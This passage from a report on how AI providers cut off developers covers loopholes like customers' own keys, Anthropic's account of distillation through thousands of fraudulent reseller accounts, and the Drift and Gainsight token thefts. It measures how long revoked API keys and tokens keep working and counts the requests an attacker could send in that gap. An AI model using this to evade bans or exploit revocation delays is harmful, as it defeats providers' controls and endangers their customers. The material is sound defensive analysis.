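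OpenAI explained that a key or gateway account worked only for the chat and agent features that run on the user's own computer. It did not cover Cursor's autocomplete, automatic model selection, cloud agents or command-line tool. A company that relied on cloud agents would have lost OpenAI's models there, even with a key or gateway account.

The Azure route also had faults. In one thread on Cursor's forum, *Azure OpenAI BYOK in Cursor Agent fails with “model is required”* (BYOK means "bring your own key"), a user reported that a key which worked elsewhere failed in Cursor. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, blamed a known bug on Cursor's side and said there was no workaround using the customer's own key. In another thread, *Azure Open Ai Model with Key stop working, works from curl*, a user whose key failed with GPT-5 models was advised to try an older model or use Cursor's built-in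 access. OpenAI was planning to end that built-in access, so a provider should test the alternatives it recommends before the deadline. OpenAI eventually kept the built-in access, so nobody had to rely on the alternatives.

Whether these routes would have made the withdrawal incomplete depends on OpenAI's aim. Ending the contract would have been enough to stop dealing with SpaceX as a customer, since each remaining user would have had their own account with OpenAI or a gateway. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that direct contracts with users could make it easier for OpenAI to tell who was doing what and to enforce its rules. But if OpenAI wanted to keep the models' outputs away from SpaceX, the routes left a gap, because SpaceX's software would still have handled those outputs. According to the forum reply about the bug, requests made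 with a user's key go "directly to your provider", but the writer was explaining who pays for them, and the remark does not establish what Cursor can record.

A provider should write down the purpose of a withdrawal before it draws up the list of routes. A user's own key belongs on the list if the purpose is to stop the outputs reaching a particular company, but not if it is only to end a contract.

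### Coming back under another name

An excluded developer may open a new account in another name, use an affiliated company, or buy access from a service that resells the model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said the developers, which its regional rules already excluded, were training their own models on Claude's outputs.

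The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which is not much for a customer that builds software with a model. Many of them may have seemed unremarkable individually. Anthropic says it recognized them because variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Unauthorised resellers supplied the access. One ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The resellers used third-party clouds as well as Anthropic's API, and they replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

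Banning such accounts one at a time won't work. A provider that closed 100 a day would need 200 days to close 20,000, and the reseller could replace them faster than that. It makes more sense to map the whole group and close all the accounts at once, but they keep working while the provider maps them. Even a short delay can give away something valuable. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

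Anthropic linked the accounts through network addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic said it was highly confident in its conclusions, but it described the evidence in general terms and did not release the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check how many of the 24,000 accounts it attributed correctly.

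### Checks on new customers, and who pays for them

Identity checks can make it expensive for a banned developer to return. If passing a check takes $20 worth of time and documents, a new company spends that once. Verifying a network of 20,000 accounts would cost $400,000, plus $20 for each replacement account, provided that the same documents can't be reused. Limiting how much unverified accounts can use the models has a similar effect. If Anthropic had allowed each of them only 100 exchanges in total, 16 million exchanges would have required 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000. But an honest student could use up 100 exchanges in an afternoon.

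Identity checks burden some legitimate customers more than others. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. These routes also serve the people with the least documentation. A large bank can produce a registration number and years of financial records, but a student in a country with unreliable official documents may have nothing that a checking service accepts. A security researcher may have good reasons not to hand over a passport. Once the provider stores copies of passports, a thief who breaks into its systems can steal them, harming customers who were never under suspicion.

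A provider could reasonably ask for little proof of identity at first, and for more as an account's usage grows or as it requests more dangerous capabilities. Most new customers would then never need to show a passport. But a network can spread its work over many small accounts, as these resellers apparently did, so the provider still has to look for accounts that act together.

Ownership checks are meant to identify who controls a company, which a provider needs to know to enforce a rule like Anthropic's exclusion of firms that are majority-owned from unsupported countries. The provider can compare the applicant's declaration with a company register, but some registers don't list the ultimate owners, and others are out of date. A check at sign-up also can't detect a sale two years later. Asking for a new declaration each year and requiring customers to report a change of control would catch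 some of these cases, with little extra work for honest customers.

Payment records are easier to use because the provider already has them. Anthropic found shared payment methods among the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. But a consultancy might also pay for thirty clients' accounts with one card, and a university department might share a card across its accounts. A shared card therefore justifies examining a group of accounts but is weak grounds for closing them all.

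The provider also has to decide how closely a new company must resemble a banned one before the ban applies to it too. If Brackley's owners register a new company and sell the same product to the same customers, the provider can fairly treat it as Brackley. But an engineer who had no part in the misconduct may also leave Brackley and start her own business. She may work from the same city, know the same people and write similar code, so an automated system might well link her to Brackley. The ban should follow whoever controlled the misconduct, because otherwise anyone who once worked for a banned company could find it hard to work with the model again.

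Notifying resellers lets them close routes that the provider cannot close itself. A useful notice contains the company's legal name and registration number, any account identifiers the provider knows, the accounts to be closed and the date. It should leave out customers' prompts and staff names unless the reseller needs them to find the right accounts. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Such sharing makes it harder for a banned developer to move to another provider. It also spreads mistakes, because if one provider wrongly identifies a company, several others may refuse it without examining the case themselves. The provider should record everyone it notifies so that it can send them a correction if it clears the developer.

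## Choosing how much to cut off and how fast

Once the provider has listed Brackley's routes to the model, it has to decide how many to close and how much warning to give. The measures below run roughly from narrowest to widest.

| What the provider withdraws | Harm it stops | Who gets hurt |
|---|---|---|
| One key | Misuse through that key, for example by a stranger who copied it | Users of the program that relies on the key, until Brackley installs another |
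| One function, such as running commands unattended | Misuse that needs the function, through any of Brackley's keys | Customers who use that function |
| One project | Misuse by the team or product that uses the project | Every customer of that product |
| New models only | Harm that only a more capable model would make possible | Brackley, which falls behind its rivals, and customers who want the new model |
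| New customers only | Growth in the number of people exposed to the product | Brackley's sales, and people who wanted to sign up |
| The whole company | All misuse through Brackley's own accounts | All of Brackley's staff and customers |
| Everyone who depends on it | Misuse through customers' own keys, and through other products built on Brackley's | Companies that may never have heard of Brackley |

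Withholding new models suits a provider that worries about what a developer might do later, as OpenAI did when it refused to supply Cursor with Astra. It doesn't stop misuse that is already happening. Neither does a freeze on new customers, but a freeze limits the damage if the product turns out to be unsafe.

A provider can easily block a project because every key belongs to one. But Brackley set up its projects for its own convenience, and the live project may contain both a harmless autocomplete and an agent that attacks other companies' computers. Blocking a particular function is more precise if the provider can recognise it. The provider can refuse Brackley a whole model or a tool that runs commands, but refusing only requests for malicious code is much harder because Brackley can describe the same program in innocent terms.

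The widest measure is rare. One example is the worldwide suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5, which followed a government order.

How fast to revoke access is a separate decision from how much to revoke, and the provider may not be free to make it. DigiCert, a certification authority, once had to revoke certificates by a fixed deadline. OpenAI was able to delay revoking one of its own certificates.

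### What a day's notice is worth

Suppose the provider sees signs in its logs that Brackley's staff are using Brackley's agent to break into other companies' systems. Either the break-ins are real and do $20,000 of damage an hour, or the provider has misread some unusual but legitimate work that does no damage.

Cutting Brackley off now would cost its customers $200,000, because they would lose the assistant in the middle of their work. With 24 hours' notice most of them could switch to another tool, and the cost would fall to $40,000. But if Brackley is guilty, the break-ins would continue for those 24 hours and do $480,000 of damage.

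If *p* is the probability that Brackley is at fault, the expected cost of waiting is 480,000*p* + 40,000, while cutting off at once costs 200,000 whatever *p* is. The two are equal when 480,000*p* = 160,000, so cutting off at once is cheaper if *p* is above one third.

At *p* = 0.3, waiting is slightly cheaper, at $184,000 against $200,000. But the provider can do much better by blocking the agent at once and giving 24 hours' notice before cutting off everything else. Suppose blocking the agent removes 80% of the harm and costs the customers who use it $20,000. The remaining 20% would be $96,000 over the day if Brackley is guilty, or $28,800 on average at *p* = 0.3. Adding the $20,000 and the $40,000 for the later cut-off gives $88,800, less than half the cost of either alternative.

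| Probability of fault | Cut off everything now | Give 24 hours' notice | Block the agent now, give notice of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $200,000 | $88,000 | $69,600 |
| 0.3 | $200,000 | $184,000 | $88,800 |
| 0.6 | $200,000 | $328,000 | $117,600 |
| 0.9 | $200,000 | $472,000 | $146,400 |

Blocking the agent first is better than waiting whenever *p* is above about 5%. On these figures, it is also better than an immediate cut-off, even if the provider is certain of Brackley's guilt, because the remaining harm ($96,000) is less than the $140,000 that customers save by having a day to prepare for the rest of the cut-off.

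This result depends heavily on the assumption that blocking the agent removes 80% of the harm. If it removed only half, the combined option would cost 240,000*p* + 60,000, and an immediate cut-off would be cheaper once *p* passed 58%. So before relying on a partial block, the provider should check how much of the suspicious traffic uses the function it plans to block.

### Where the comparison breaks down

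The calculation treats a dollar lost by Brackley's customers as equal to a dollar lost by the victims of the break-ins. That is tolerable for ordinary business losses, which somebody can repay later. It's a poor guide when the harm is permanent, as it could be if the agent helped someone shut down a hospital's computers.

Very large potential harms also outweigh the other figures. If waiting a day risked $100 million in damage instead of $480,000, cutting the developer off at once would be cheaper whenever the probability of fault was above 0.16%. No investigation can distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%, so in practice the provider would cut off access first whenever it had a serious reason for suspicion. It would be wrong nearly every time, so it would need a quick way to restore access for developers it had wrongly suspected.

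For smaller harms, *p* still matters, and it is usually a guess. The detector described earlier was correct for about 9% of the accounts it flagged, and for about 65% of those that a reviewer then confirmed. If the provider could choose only between notice and an immediate cut-off, notice would be better after a flag alone, and the cut-off would be better once a reviewer had confirmed the flag. A provider that skipped the review and assumed its detector was usually right would wrongly choose the cut-off. The cost of the combined option varies less with *p*. If the provider knows only that *p* is between 0.1 and 0.6, waiting could cost anywhere from $88,000 to $328,000, while blocking the agent first would cost between about $70,000 and $118,000.

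The calculation also assumes that Brackley's behavior doesn't change after the warning. An innocent company would use the 24 hours to help its customers move, but a guilty one might use them to run as many break-ins as it could, copy what it wanted from the model and open accounts under other names. If the warning tripled the hourly damage, the threshold for cutting off at once would fall from 33% to 11%. And if Brackley had new accounts ready by the deadline, the cut-off wouldn't stop the harm. Giving notice therefore makes most sense when the developer is careless rather than dishonest, or when the provider has already blocked whatever a dishonest developer would want most.

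### Salesforce and Drift

The comparison depends on the provider noticing harm while it is still happening. In August 2025, Salesforce, whose software stores other companies' sales and customer records, acted after most of the known theft had ended.

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent for business websites. Drift held access tokens that let it work with each customer's Salesforce records. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

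From 8 to at least 18 August, the attacker used them to copy accounts, user details, sales opportunities and support cases from many companies' Salesforce systems, then searched the copies for passwords and keys to other cloud services (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

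On 20 August, two days after the last known theft from Salesforce, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from AppExchange, its app store. The revocation stopped the attacker from returning with the same tokens, but it did not disable the passwords and keys already copied, which each customer had to find and replace.

Salesloft asked Drift's administrators to reconnect to Salesforce straight away, which was probably premature. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so customers who reconnected may have placed new tokens in a system that the attacker could still reach.

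The first estimate of the damage was also too low. Salesloft told customers that the incident affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace.

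Salesforce went further. Its *Security Advisory* (2025) records that the company disabled Drift's connection at 04:09 UTC on 28 August. About 15 hours later, Salesforce announced that it had disabled every other Salesloft integration. Salesloft may have had little warning, since its outage log, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), shows that it was still "investigating reports of disconnects" 43 minutes after the announcement.

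The wider cut-off affected customers of Salesloft's main product, a tool salespeople use to contact potential buyers. These customers could still send emails and make calls, but the tool no longer recorded this activity in Salesforce or imported records from it. Sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Orum's *Salesforce and Salesloft* (2025) warned customers using a third company's sales software that they might see errors too.

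Salesforce restored the Salesloft integrations on 7 September, after ten days, but not the Drift integration. Each customer's records in Salesforce and Salesloft had diverged during the outage, so Salesloft had to help customers reconcile them before it could turn syncing back on. Salesloft closed the incident on 29 October.

Drift itself took longer to restore. Salesloft shut it down completely on 5 September and brought its core features back on 16 September, with some integrations still missing. Salesforce marked its notice as resolved in June 2026, but the latest update, from the previous September, still said that Drift would remain disabled until further notice.

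Disabling Drift was easy to justify because the attacker had used its tokens and might still have been inside its systems. The evidence against the rest of Salesloft was weaker. Salesloft said on 28 August that it had found no malicious activity in its other integrations, and Mandiant later found nothing there beyond limited reconnaissance. With hindsight, customers of the main product lost the connection for ten days with no known benefit.

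Salesforce's caution on the first day was reasonable, because it didn't have Mandiant's findings when it decided. It knew that one of Salesloft's products had exposed hundreds of companies, and it had only Salesloft's assurance that the other, its main product, was safe. If the attacker had also held tokens for the main product, leaving them active for ten days could have led to a second theft of similar size.

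Salesforce might have had a narrower option, though. Salesloft published the network addresses that genuine Drift traffic should come from, and said that successful connections from anywhere else were suspect. If Salesforce could have limited the main product's connections to a similar list, it could have blocked stolen tokens used from outside Salesloft's systems and kept the product running. An attacker inside those systems would have got past this check, so the measure would have been only partial, like blocking only Brackley's agent.

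### Salesforce and Gainsight

Three months later, Salesforce made the wide cut-off first. According to Security Boulevard's *Security Advisory* (2025), Salesforce announced on 19 November 2025 that it had detected unusual activity associated with applications from Gainsight, whose software helps businesses keep their customers. It revoked the applications' active tokens and temporarily removed the applications from AppExchange.

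TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports that the hacking group ShinyHunters had used secrets from the Drift theft to steal Gainsight's customer contact and licensing data. If the attackers first got into Gainsight this way, revoking Drift's tokens in August left open a route that nobody had yet noticed.

The attackers may have had weeks to steal data. FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States, urged vendors that used Gainsight to check their logs from 23 October, nearly four weeks before the revocation. That date suggests that Salesforce again acted late, although it doesn't prove that anyone stole data that early.

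Estimates of the number of victims differed widely. Nudge Security (2025) noted that Gainsight at first knew of only three affected organisations. Briefly's *Gainsight Expands Impacted Customer List Following Salesforce Security Alert* reports that Salesforce had lengthened the list by 21 November without giving a total, and that Gainsight's chief executive said only a handful of customers had data affected. TechRadar wrote that hundreds of organisations had potentially lost data. These figures are compatible, because an application can expose many customers while the attacker takes data from only a few.

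Salesforce also disconnected Staircase, another Gainsight product. According to Briefly, Gainsight said that Staircase was unaffected and that Salesforce had acted out of caution. Salesforce itself had given that reason in August for disconnecting Salesloft's main product. The wait for Gainsight's customers to be reconnected is less well documented than the Salesloft outage, so it is hard to say how much the precaution disrupted their work.

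In both cases the first count of victims was too low, so a platform that bases its response on the first day's count will tend to cut off too little. This is a good reason to start with a wide suspension and narrow it as the platform learns more. But the Salesloft outage shows that even a reversible suspension can do a lot of harm, and that the harm grows with each day the two systems run separately. The platform should decide on the first day what evidence would let it reconnect the products that nobody has shown to be compromised.

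Salesforce hasn't always cut off everything a developer offers. In June 2026 it detected unusual activity involving Klue Battlecards, an application from Klue. Salesforce disconnected that application, and its *Security Advisory* (2026) mentions no other Klue product.

### Keeping dangerous functions in a separate tier

Salesforce had to work out during an emergency how Salesloft's products were related. An AI provider can do some of this work in advance by putting its riskiest functions in a separate tier that only vetted customers can use. It can then remove a customer from that tier without changing the customer's ordinary access.

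OpenAI gives some customers more access than others to its models' cybersecurity capabilities. A model that finds software flaws can help the owner fix them or an attacker exploit them, so OpenAI's ordinary models refuse many requests to find them. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved customers access to more capable or more permissive models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes one of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to vetted defenders in August 2026. In September, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber features.

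If Brackley were in such a programme and the provider suspected it of break-ins, the provider could remove it from the tier within minutes, and Brackley's customers would still have their coding assistant. This is the same as blocking the agent first in the cost comparison, except that the provider has already decided which functions count as dangerous and knows who has access to them.

OpenAI publishes the conditions for removal in a contract that customers accept when they apply. Customers may use the programme only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work, and only for their own staff. OpenAI approves specific organisation accounts, API keys and user IDs, which customers may not share. Giving false information in the application, or failing to report later changes to that information, is a material breach.

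OpenAI can act without showing that anyone broke these rules. Another clause lets it take any action it considers necessary "in its sole discretion" to protect its services or its business, including suspending or ending the customer's access to the programme without a refund. OpenAI can also ask for more documents or impose further limits, which are useful intermediate steps, but it doesn't have to try them first. The contract sets no notice period for removal and describes no appeal.

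Giving OpenAI this much discretion can be defended, because an advanced hacking tool could do so much harm that even a small probability of misuse can justify an immediate block. But the customers are security teams, and one might lose the tool while fighting off an attack. A short suspension, with a promised date for a decision, would protect OpenAI almost as well and let the customer plan.

A company that exaggerated its security work in its application could lose its ordinary access as well as its place in the tier, because a false statement in the application breaches both the programme's terms and the customer's main agreement with OpenAI. Customers who use the programme through Amazon Bedrock have a separate main agreement, and OpenAI may need Amazon's help to remove them.

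Anthropic has been more selective with Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it gave roughly 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, subject to entry requirements.

Anthropic does not appear to have published conditions for removing a partner, though the agreements that partners signed may contain them. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* reports that those agreements contained confidentiality terms, which Anthropic later relaxed so that partners could share what they found. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* states that the company provides preview services temporarily. If those terms cover Mythos Preview, a partner could lose access without doing anything wrong.

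With about 200 partners, Anthropic can discuss each problem directly, so it needs published rules less than a provider with a million accounts does. But the partners' customers can't see the agreements, so a bank that relies on a partner to check its software can't judge how secure that arrangement is.

An organisation that lost access to Mythos could still use Fable for most work other than high-risk security tasks. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, reports that Anthropic describes the later models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and declines high-risk security requests or passes them to another model, while Mythos relaxes those safeguards for vetted organisations.

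A partner that loses access keeps what it has already learned. By June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and a partner that lost access would still know about the ones it had found, including any not yet repaired.

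## Cutting off API keys and access tokens

Suppose the provider deletes the key in Brackley's live product, and its main database records the deletion at once. The servers that handle Brackley's requests may still accept the key, because many of them do not check that database for every request. The revocation window is the time between revoking a credential and the last request accepted with it. It can last less than a second or more than an hour, depending on how the servers check credentials.

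### The path of a request

Large services differ in their design, but a request from Brackley's assistant to a model usually goes through steps like these:

1. Brackley's program sends the request and the key to a gateway, a server that receives traffic from customers. If the gateway checked the same key half a minute ago, it may reuse the result.
2. If it has no recent result, the gateway looks the key up in a database. The provider keeps copies of this database in several parts of the world, and the nearest copy may not show the deletion yet.
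3. The gateway forwards the request to the servers that run the model, with an internal label identifying the customer. Those servers rely on the label and do not check the key again.
4. The request may wait in a queue. A job that joined the queue at 11:59 can start after noon.
5. The model returns its answer piece by piece, sometimes over several minutes. The key was valid when the answer began, and normally nothing checks it again before the end.

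Steps 1 and 2 can let in new requests after noon, while steps 3 to 5 let earlier requests finish. Propagation (the spread of the deletion to every server that needs it) can take longer than any single step because the delays add up. If a copy of the database can be ten minutes out of date and a gateway reuses each result for five minutes, the gateway could read an outdated record at 12:10 and accept the key until 12:15.

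### Lookups, caches and signed tokens

A server that looks up every credential in one central record stops accepting a revoked key almost immediately. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes a standard form of this lookup for OAuth, the usual system for giving a program limited access to a user's account. The server that holds the user's data sends the access token to the authorisation server, which issues tokens. The authorisation server checks, among other things, that the token has not expired or been revoked, and replies that it is active or inactive. It should not say why a token is inactive, so the server that refuses the developer's request can't explain the refusal.

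A server can also store the reply temporarily in a cache. If it keeps replies for a minute and receives the reply "active" one second before the revocation, the revoked token works there for another 59 seconds.

A self-contained token lists who holds it, what it permits and when it expires, and the issuer signs it. Any server with the issuer's public key can check the signature without looking the token up, much as a Mac checks the signature on Brackley's app. The signature shows that the issuer once approved the token, but it does not prove that the issuer still wants servers to honour it (API Evangelist, 2026). The token works until it expires unless the server also receives newer information, such as a list of revoked tokens.

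Suppose Brackley's product sends 50 requests a second, spread evenly over ten of the provider's servers.

| How the servers check | Lookups per minute | Longest window |
|---|---|---|
| Look up every request | 3,000 | Close to zero |
| Keep each result for one second | At most 600 | 1 second |
| Keep each result for one minute | 10 | 1 minute |
| Keep each result for ten minutes | 1 | 10 minutes |
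| Accept a signed token that lasts an hour | None | 60 minutes |

A one-minute cache removes more than 99% of the lookups. For a busy key like Brackley's, extending the cache to ten minutes isn't worthwhile, because it saves only nine more lookups a minute and lets a revoked key keep working for up to ten times as long. A long cache saves more when a provider has many quiet keys. If each server receives a key only once every five minutes, a one-minute cache saves nothing.

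Richer leaves system designers to decide how long the cache lasts, weighing the load against the sensitivity of what the token protects. He suggests that highly sensitive systems can do without a cache.

Central lookups also create a single point of failure. If the lookup service stops responding, a server without a cache must either accept every credential, including revoked ones, or refuse every customer. Accepting every credential gives someone with a revoked key a reason to overload the lookup service.

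As a compromise, servers could normally keep lookup results for one minute, but during an outage reuse them for up to ten minutes and refuse any key they haven't seen recently. Most busy customers wouldn't notice an eight-minute outage, although a key revoked just before it might work throughout. That seems reasonable for ordinary uses of a model. For a restricted tier, such as the cybersecurity programmes described earlier, it would be safer to refuse requests until the lookup service recovers.

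### Short-lived tokens and refresh tokens

A provider can keep the speed of signed access tokens and limit how long a developer can use them after being cut off by making them expire quickly. Brackley's program then exchanges its refresh token for a new access token whenever the old one expires, and the authorisation server can check Brackley's standing at each exchange. If the server has revoked the refresh token, Brackley gets no new access token, and the last one soon expires.

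Shorter token lifetimes mean more exchanges. If a million programs each hold a token that lasts an hour, the authorisation server handles about 280 exchanges a second. Five-minute tokens raise that to about 3,300. Shorter lifetimes also make outages more disruptive. If the server is down for ten minutes, every program that uses five-minute tokens will stop, but only about a sixth of those that use hourly tokens will.

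*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard way for a program to cancel its own tokens. A compliant server must let programs revoke refresh tokens, and should let them revoke access tokens too. When a program revokes a refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same grant, if it can. When a program revokes an access token, the server may cancel the refresh token but doesn't have to. So if Brackley revokes only a copied access token, a thief who also has the refresh token may be able to get a new access token within seconds.

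A success code from the server also doesn't prove that a token has been revoked. The server returns code 200, the usual sign of success, both when it has revoked the token and when the token it received was invalid. If an administrator leaves off the last character while copying a token, the server returns 200 and the real token still works. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that even a successful revocation may not have reached every server. Code 503 means that the service is unavailable, and the program that sent the request must assume that the token still exists. A script that sends a thousand revocations without checking the replies could leave some of the tokens active.

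This standard covers a program that gives up its own tokens, so it is little use against a developer who wants to keep them. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that a company's identity provider or security software could send to an authorisation server to cancel all of one user's tokens and make the user log in again. That would help if an attacker took over an engineer's account. Excluding Brackley instead requires cancelling every token that any user has granted to that developer. The authorisation server can do this quickly only if it can search its records by developer.

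### Telling other companies about a revocation

Often one company learns of a problem and another has to act on it. Brackley's engineers might log in to the provider's website through Brackley's own identity provider, a service that confirms who they are. If Brackley dismisses an engineer and closes her account with that service, the provider may not know, and her session on its website stays open.

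The OpenID Foundation (2025), which publishes identity standards, noted that such sessions often last days or weeks, and that systems relying on another company's login had no standard way to receive security updates after the user logged in. In September 2025 it approved three specifications to address this. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends security events to another, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about sessions and credentials, and the third specification covers changes to accounts. The foundation named Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters.

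*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines one event for a revoked session and another for a created, changed, revoked or deleted credential. An event can include the time of the revocation, a reason for administrators and a separate reason for the user. In one example, the sender issued the event 168 seconds after the revocation. The figures are only illustrative, but a receiver could compare the same two times to measure how late its notices arrive.

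The standard list of credential types includes passwords, certificates and security keys, but not API keys. Two companies can agree to add a type, and Brackley's provider and a cloud reseller would have to do this before they could use the credential event to tell each other about deleted keys.

The delivery method also affects how quickly a revocation takes effect. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft set of minimum requirements, lets the sender push events as they occur or the receiver poll for them at intervals. Polling is the default if the receiver doesn't choose. A receiver that polls every five minutes can delay a revocation by up to five minutes. The profile also requires senders to supply a test event on request, so that a receiver can detect a failed connection before it misses a real revocation.

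Pushing revocation events to servers avoids many lookups, since most credentials are never revoked. But a server that relies only on these events can't distinguish a period with no revocations from a broken connection. Combining events with short token lifetimes is safer, because if an event is lost, the revoked token keeps working for extra minutes rather than days.

### Aikido's test of deleted Google keys

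In May 2026, Leon (2026) measured how long Google's servers kept accepting deleted API keys, which programs use to access Google services, including its Gemini models. Leon, who reported the results in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, works for Aikido Security, which sells security software.

In each trial, Leon created a key, deleted it and then used it to send three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. He ran ten trials over two days from a home connection on the East Coast of the United States. The time from deletion to the last successful request ranged from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23, with a median of about 16. He made spot checks a few weeks later to rule out a temporary network fault.

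Deleted keys stopped working unevenly. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of the requests in one trial and 5% in another. Evidently, some servers had received the deletion and others hadn't, so the result depended on which server a request reached.

Leon then ran five more trials with machines in three of Google's regions, all using the same deleted key at the same time. In the first minute of the first trial, Google accepted 82% of requests from the eastern United States, 60% from western Europe and 32% from South-East Asia. Over the whole window, the median acceptance rate was about 49% for both the American and European machines and 22% for the Asian one. Leon had expected Google to keep accepting requests longest from the machines farthest from the United States. He couldn't explain the difference from outside Google, and he cautioned that a machine in Singapore doesn't necessarily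 send its requests to servers in Singapore.

The delay was the same for keys to other Google services, such as Maps, but not for other kinds of credentials. Deleting one of the newer keys made for Gemini took effect in about a minute, and deleting a service account key took about five seconds.

Aikido has a commercial reason to publicise security problems, so an independent measurement would be useful. Press reports such as Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* repeat Aikido's figures without retesting the keys. However, the method is simple enough for any Google customer to repeat, and Google did not deny the delay. According to Leon, Google closed his report as "won't fix" because it considered the delay a known property of the system and not a security issue. This response supports the finding that there is a delay, but not Aikido's figures for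 how long it lasts.

Leon accepts that gradual updates help Google run a fast worldwide service, but he argues that Google's other credentials also work at that scale and stop working much sooner. The comparison is persuasive for the newer Gemini keys, which do much the same job as the older ones. Google also stated in its deletion dialog, "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests", which was untrue for up to 23 minutes after deletion. Google could have corrected that sentence even if it could not shorten the delay.

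PPC Land (2026) dates Leon's post to 21 May. A day later, Aikido added that Google had reopened the report and was treating it as a "P0" bug, Google's most urgent category. Google does not appear to have announced a fix since then. It did announce that the Gemini API would reject unrestricted keys from 19 June, and told owners they could restrict their existing keys or create new ones. Restricting an old key limits what a thief can do with it, but probably doesn't shorten its revocation window, because Leon found the same delay regardless of which services a key could access.

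Owners can restore a deleted Google API key within 30 days of its deletion, according to Google Cloud's *gcloud services api-keys undelete*. This helps someone who has deleted the wrong key, but a thief who also controls an administrator's account could undo the deletion.

### What an attacker can do in the window

At five requests a second, a thief would send 6,900 requests in 23 minutes, the longest window. If Google accepted 49% of them, the highest regional median, about 3,400 would succeed. With the median window of 16 minutes and the Asian rate of 22%, about 1,060 would succeed.

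A thief can exceed both figures by sending requests faster than Leon did. Even at a 5% acceptance rate, a thief who sends five requests a second gets one through every four seconds on average.

A thief can do some kinds of damage with a single request. If the key gives access to Gemini, the thief can download files that the owner uploaded and read cached conversations. Creating a new credential also takes only one request. Leon cites earlier work by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted access keys for Amazon's cloud, AWS, still worked for about four seconds. An attacker could use that time to create new credentials, which would survive the deletion of the old key. Bug.hr's *Googlevi API ključevi ostaju aktivni i do pola sata nakon brisanja*, a Croatian news report, dates Agavriloae's finding to December 2025.

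A signed token can allow more requests after revocation than an API key that is slow to stop working. Suppose Brackley obtains a 60-minute token just before the provider revokes its access, and the servers check only the token's signature and expiry date. At five requests a second, Brackley could make 18,000 successful requests in the next hour, more than five times the 3,400 in the Google example. If revocation comes at a random point in the token's life, the average number of requests after revocation falls to 9,000. A five-minute token would allow at most 1,500 at the same rate.

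The five-second figure for Google's service account keys therefore does not cover the access tokens that programs often obtain with them, which last about an hour. As of 2025, Google warned in its documentation that deleting a key did not revoke tokens already obtained with it, and that the owner had to disable or delete the service account to stop them.

In October 2026, a security incident may have exposed service account keys belonging to customers of Railway, a company that hosts other developers' software. Railway advised them to replace the keys and look for unauthorised activity. EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026) adds that disabling a service account can stop access immediately but interrupts every program that uses it. A customer who saw signs of an intruder would have had good reason to accept the interruption, while others could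 reasonably have started by replacing the key and watching the logs.

Some security specialists want a common target for all providers. Honea (2026), in *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, proposes an "Open Revocable Key Standard" under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying" within 60 seconds of its discovery. Google's service account keys would meet that target comfortably, apart from tokens already issued. Revoking the newer Gemini keys would take the whole minute, leaving no time for anyone to report the leak. The word "dying" is also vague, since it could arguably describe Leon's older keys during the 23 minutes they took to stop working.

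### Work that outlives the key

Revoking a key prevents new requests, but it may not stop jobs already started with it or delete what Brackley has stored with the provider.

| What remains | Why it can survive | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| An answer in progress | The server checked the key only at the start | Close the connection |
| A live voice session | The session can outlast the credential that opened it | End the session |
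| A batch job | It is already in the queue | Cancel it and withhold the results |
| Uploaded files | They belong to the project or workspace | Block access for the whole organisation |
| A fine-tuned model | It belongs to the organisation | Disable it |
| An agent | It runs on someone else's computer and holds other companies' tokens | Notify customers and the companies that issued the tokens |

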